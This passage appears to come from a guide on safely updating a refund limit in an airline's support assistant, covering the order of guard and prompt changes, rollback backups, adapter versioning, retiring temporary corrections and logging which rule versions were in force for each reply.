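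5. **Switch in the right order.** The guard should change first when the limit goes up. If the text changed first, the assistant could promise a customer €350 and the guard would block the payment. With the guard ahead, the worst result is that a €350 claim goes to a human agent unnecessarily. When a limit goes down, the text should change first for the same reason.

6. **Keep the old version ready.** Agent Gym backs up the whole rule base before every change. The airline's backup should also include the guard code, search index, examples, adapter and exact model version, since an adapter made for one model may not work with another. Staff should decide beforehand what would trigger a return to the old version, such as a single unapproved payment above €400. Going back stops further errors but doesn't recover money already paid.

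If the airline had trained the refund limit into an adapter, it would need a separate adapter for each version of the rule set. The model could not interpret the new identifier until training had connected it to the new rules. In the meantime, the airline would have to rely on the guard and a temporary correction in the prompt, or send every claim between €300 and €400 to a human agent. It should not load the old and new adapters together, because Yang and colleagues have not tested how merged adapters resolve conflicts.

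Temporary corrections need an end date, or the prompt will slowly fill up again. Agent Gym moves a correction that applies very often into the assistant's permanent logic and then retires it. The airline can do the same once a new adapter passes its tests without the correction.

Finally, the airline's log should show which versions were in force for each reply, so that staff can later explain why a customer received €350 on 2 March but not on 27 February:

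```
time:         2 March, 09:14
rule set:     #A200-2
model:        support-model, version 5
adapter:      tone, version 3
guard:        refund check, version 2
rules loaded: refund limit (version 2), 24 others
corrections:  none
```

For rules in text or code, this record shows the exact wording or check in force, but for a trained rule it shows only the adapter and the version of the rules used to train it. Staff would have to rerun the same request on that adapter to see how it applies the limit.
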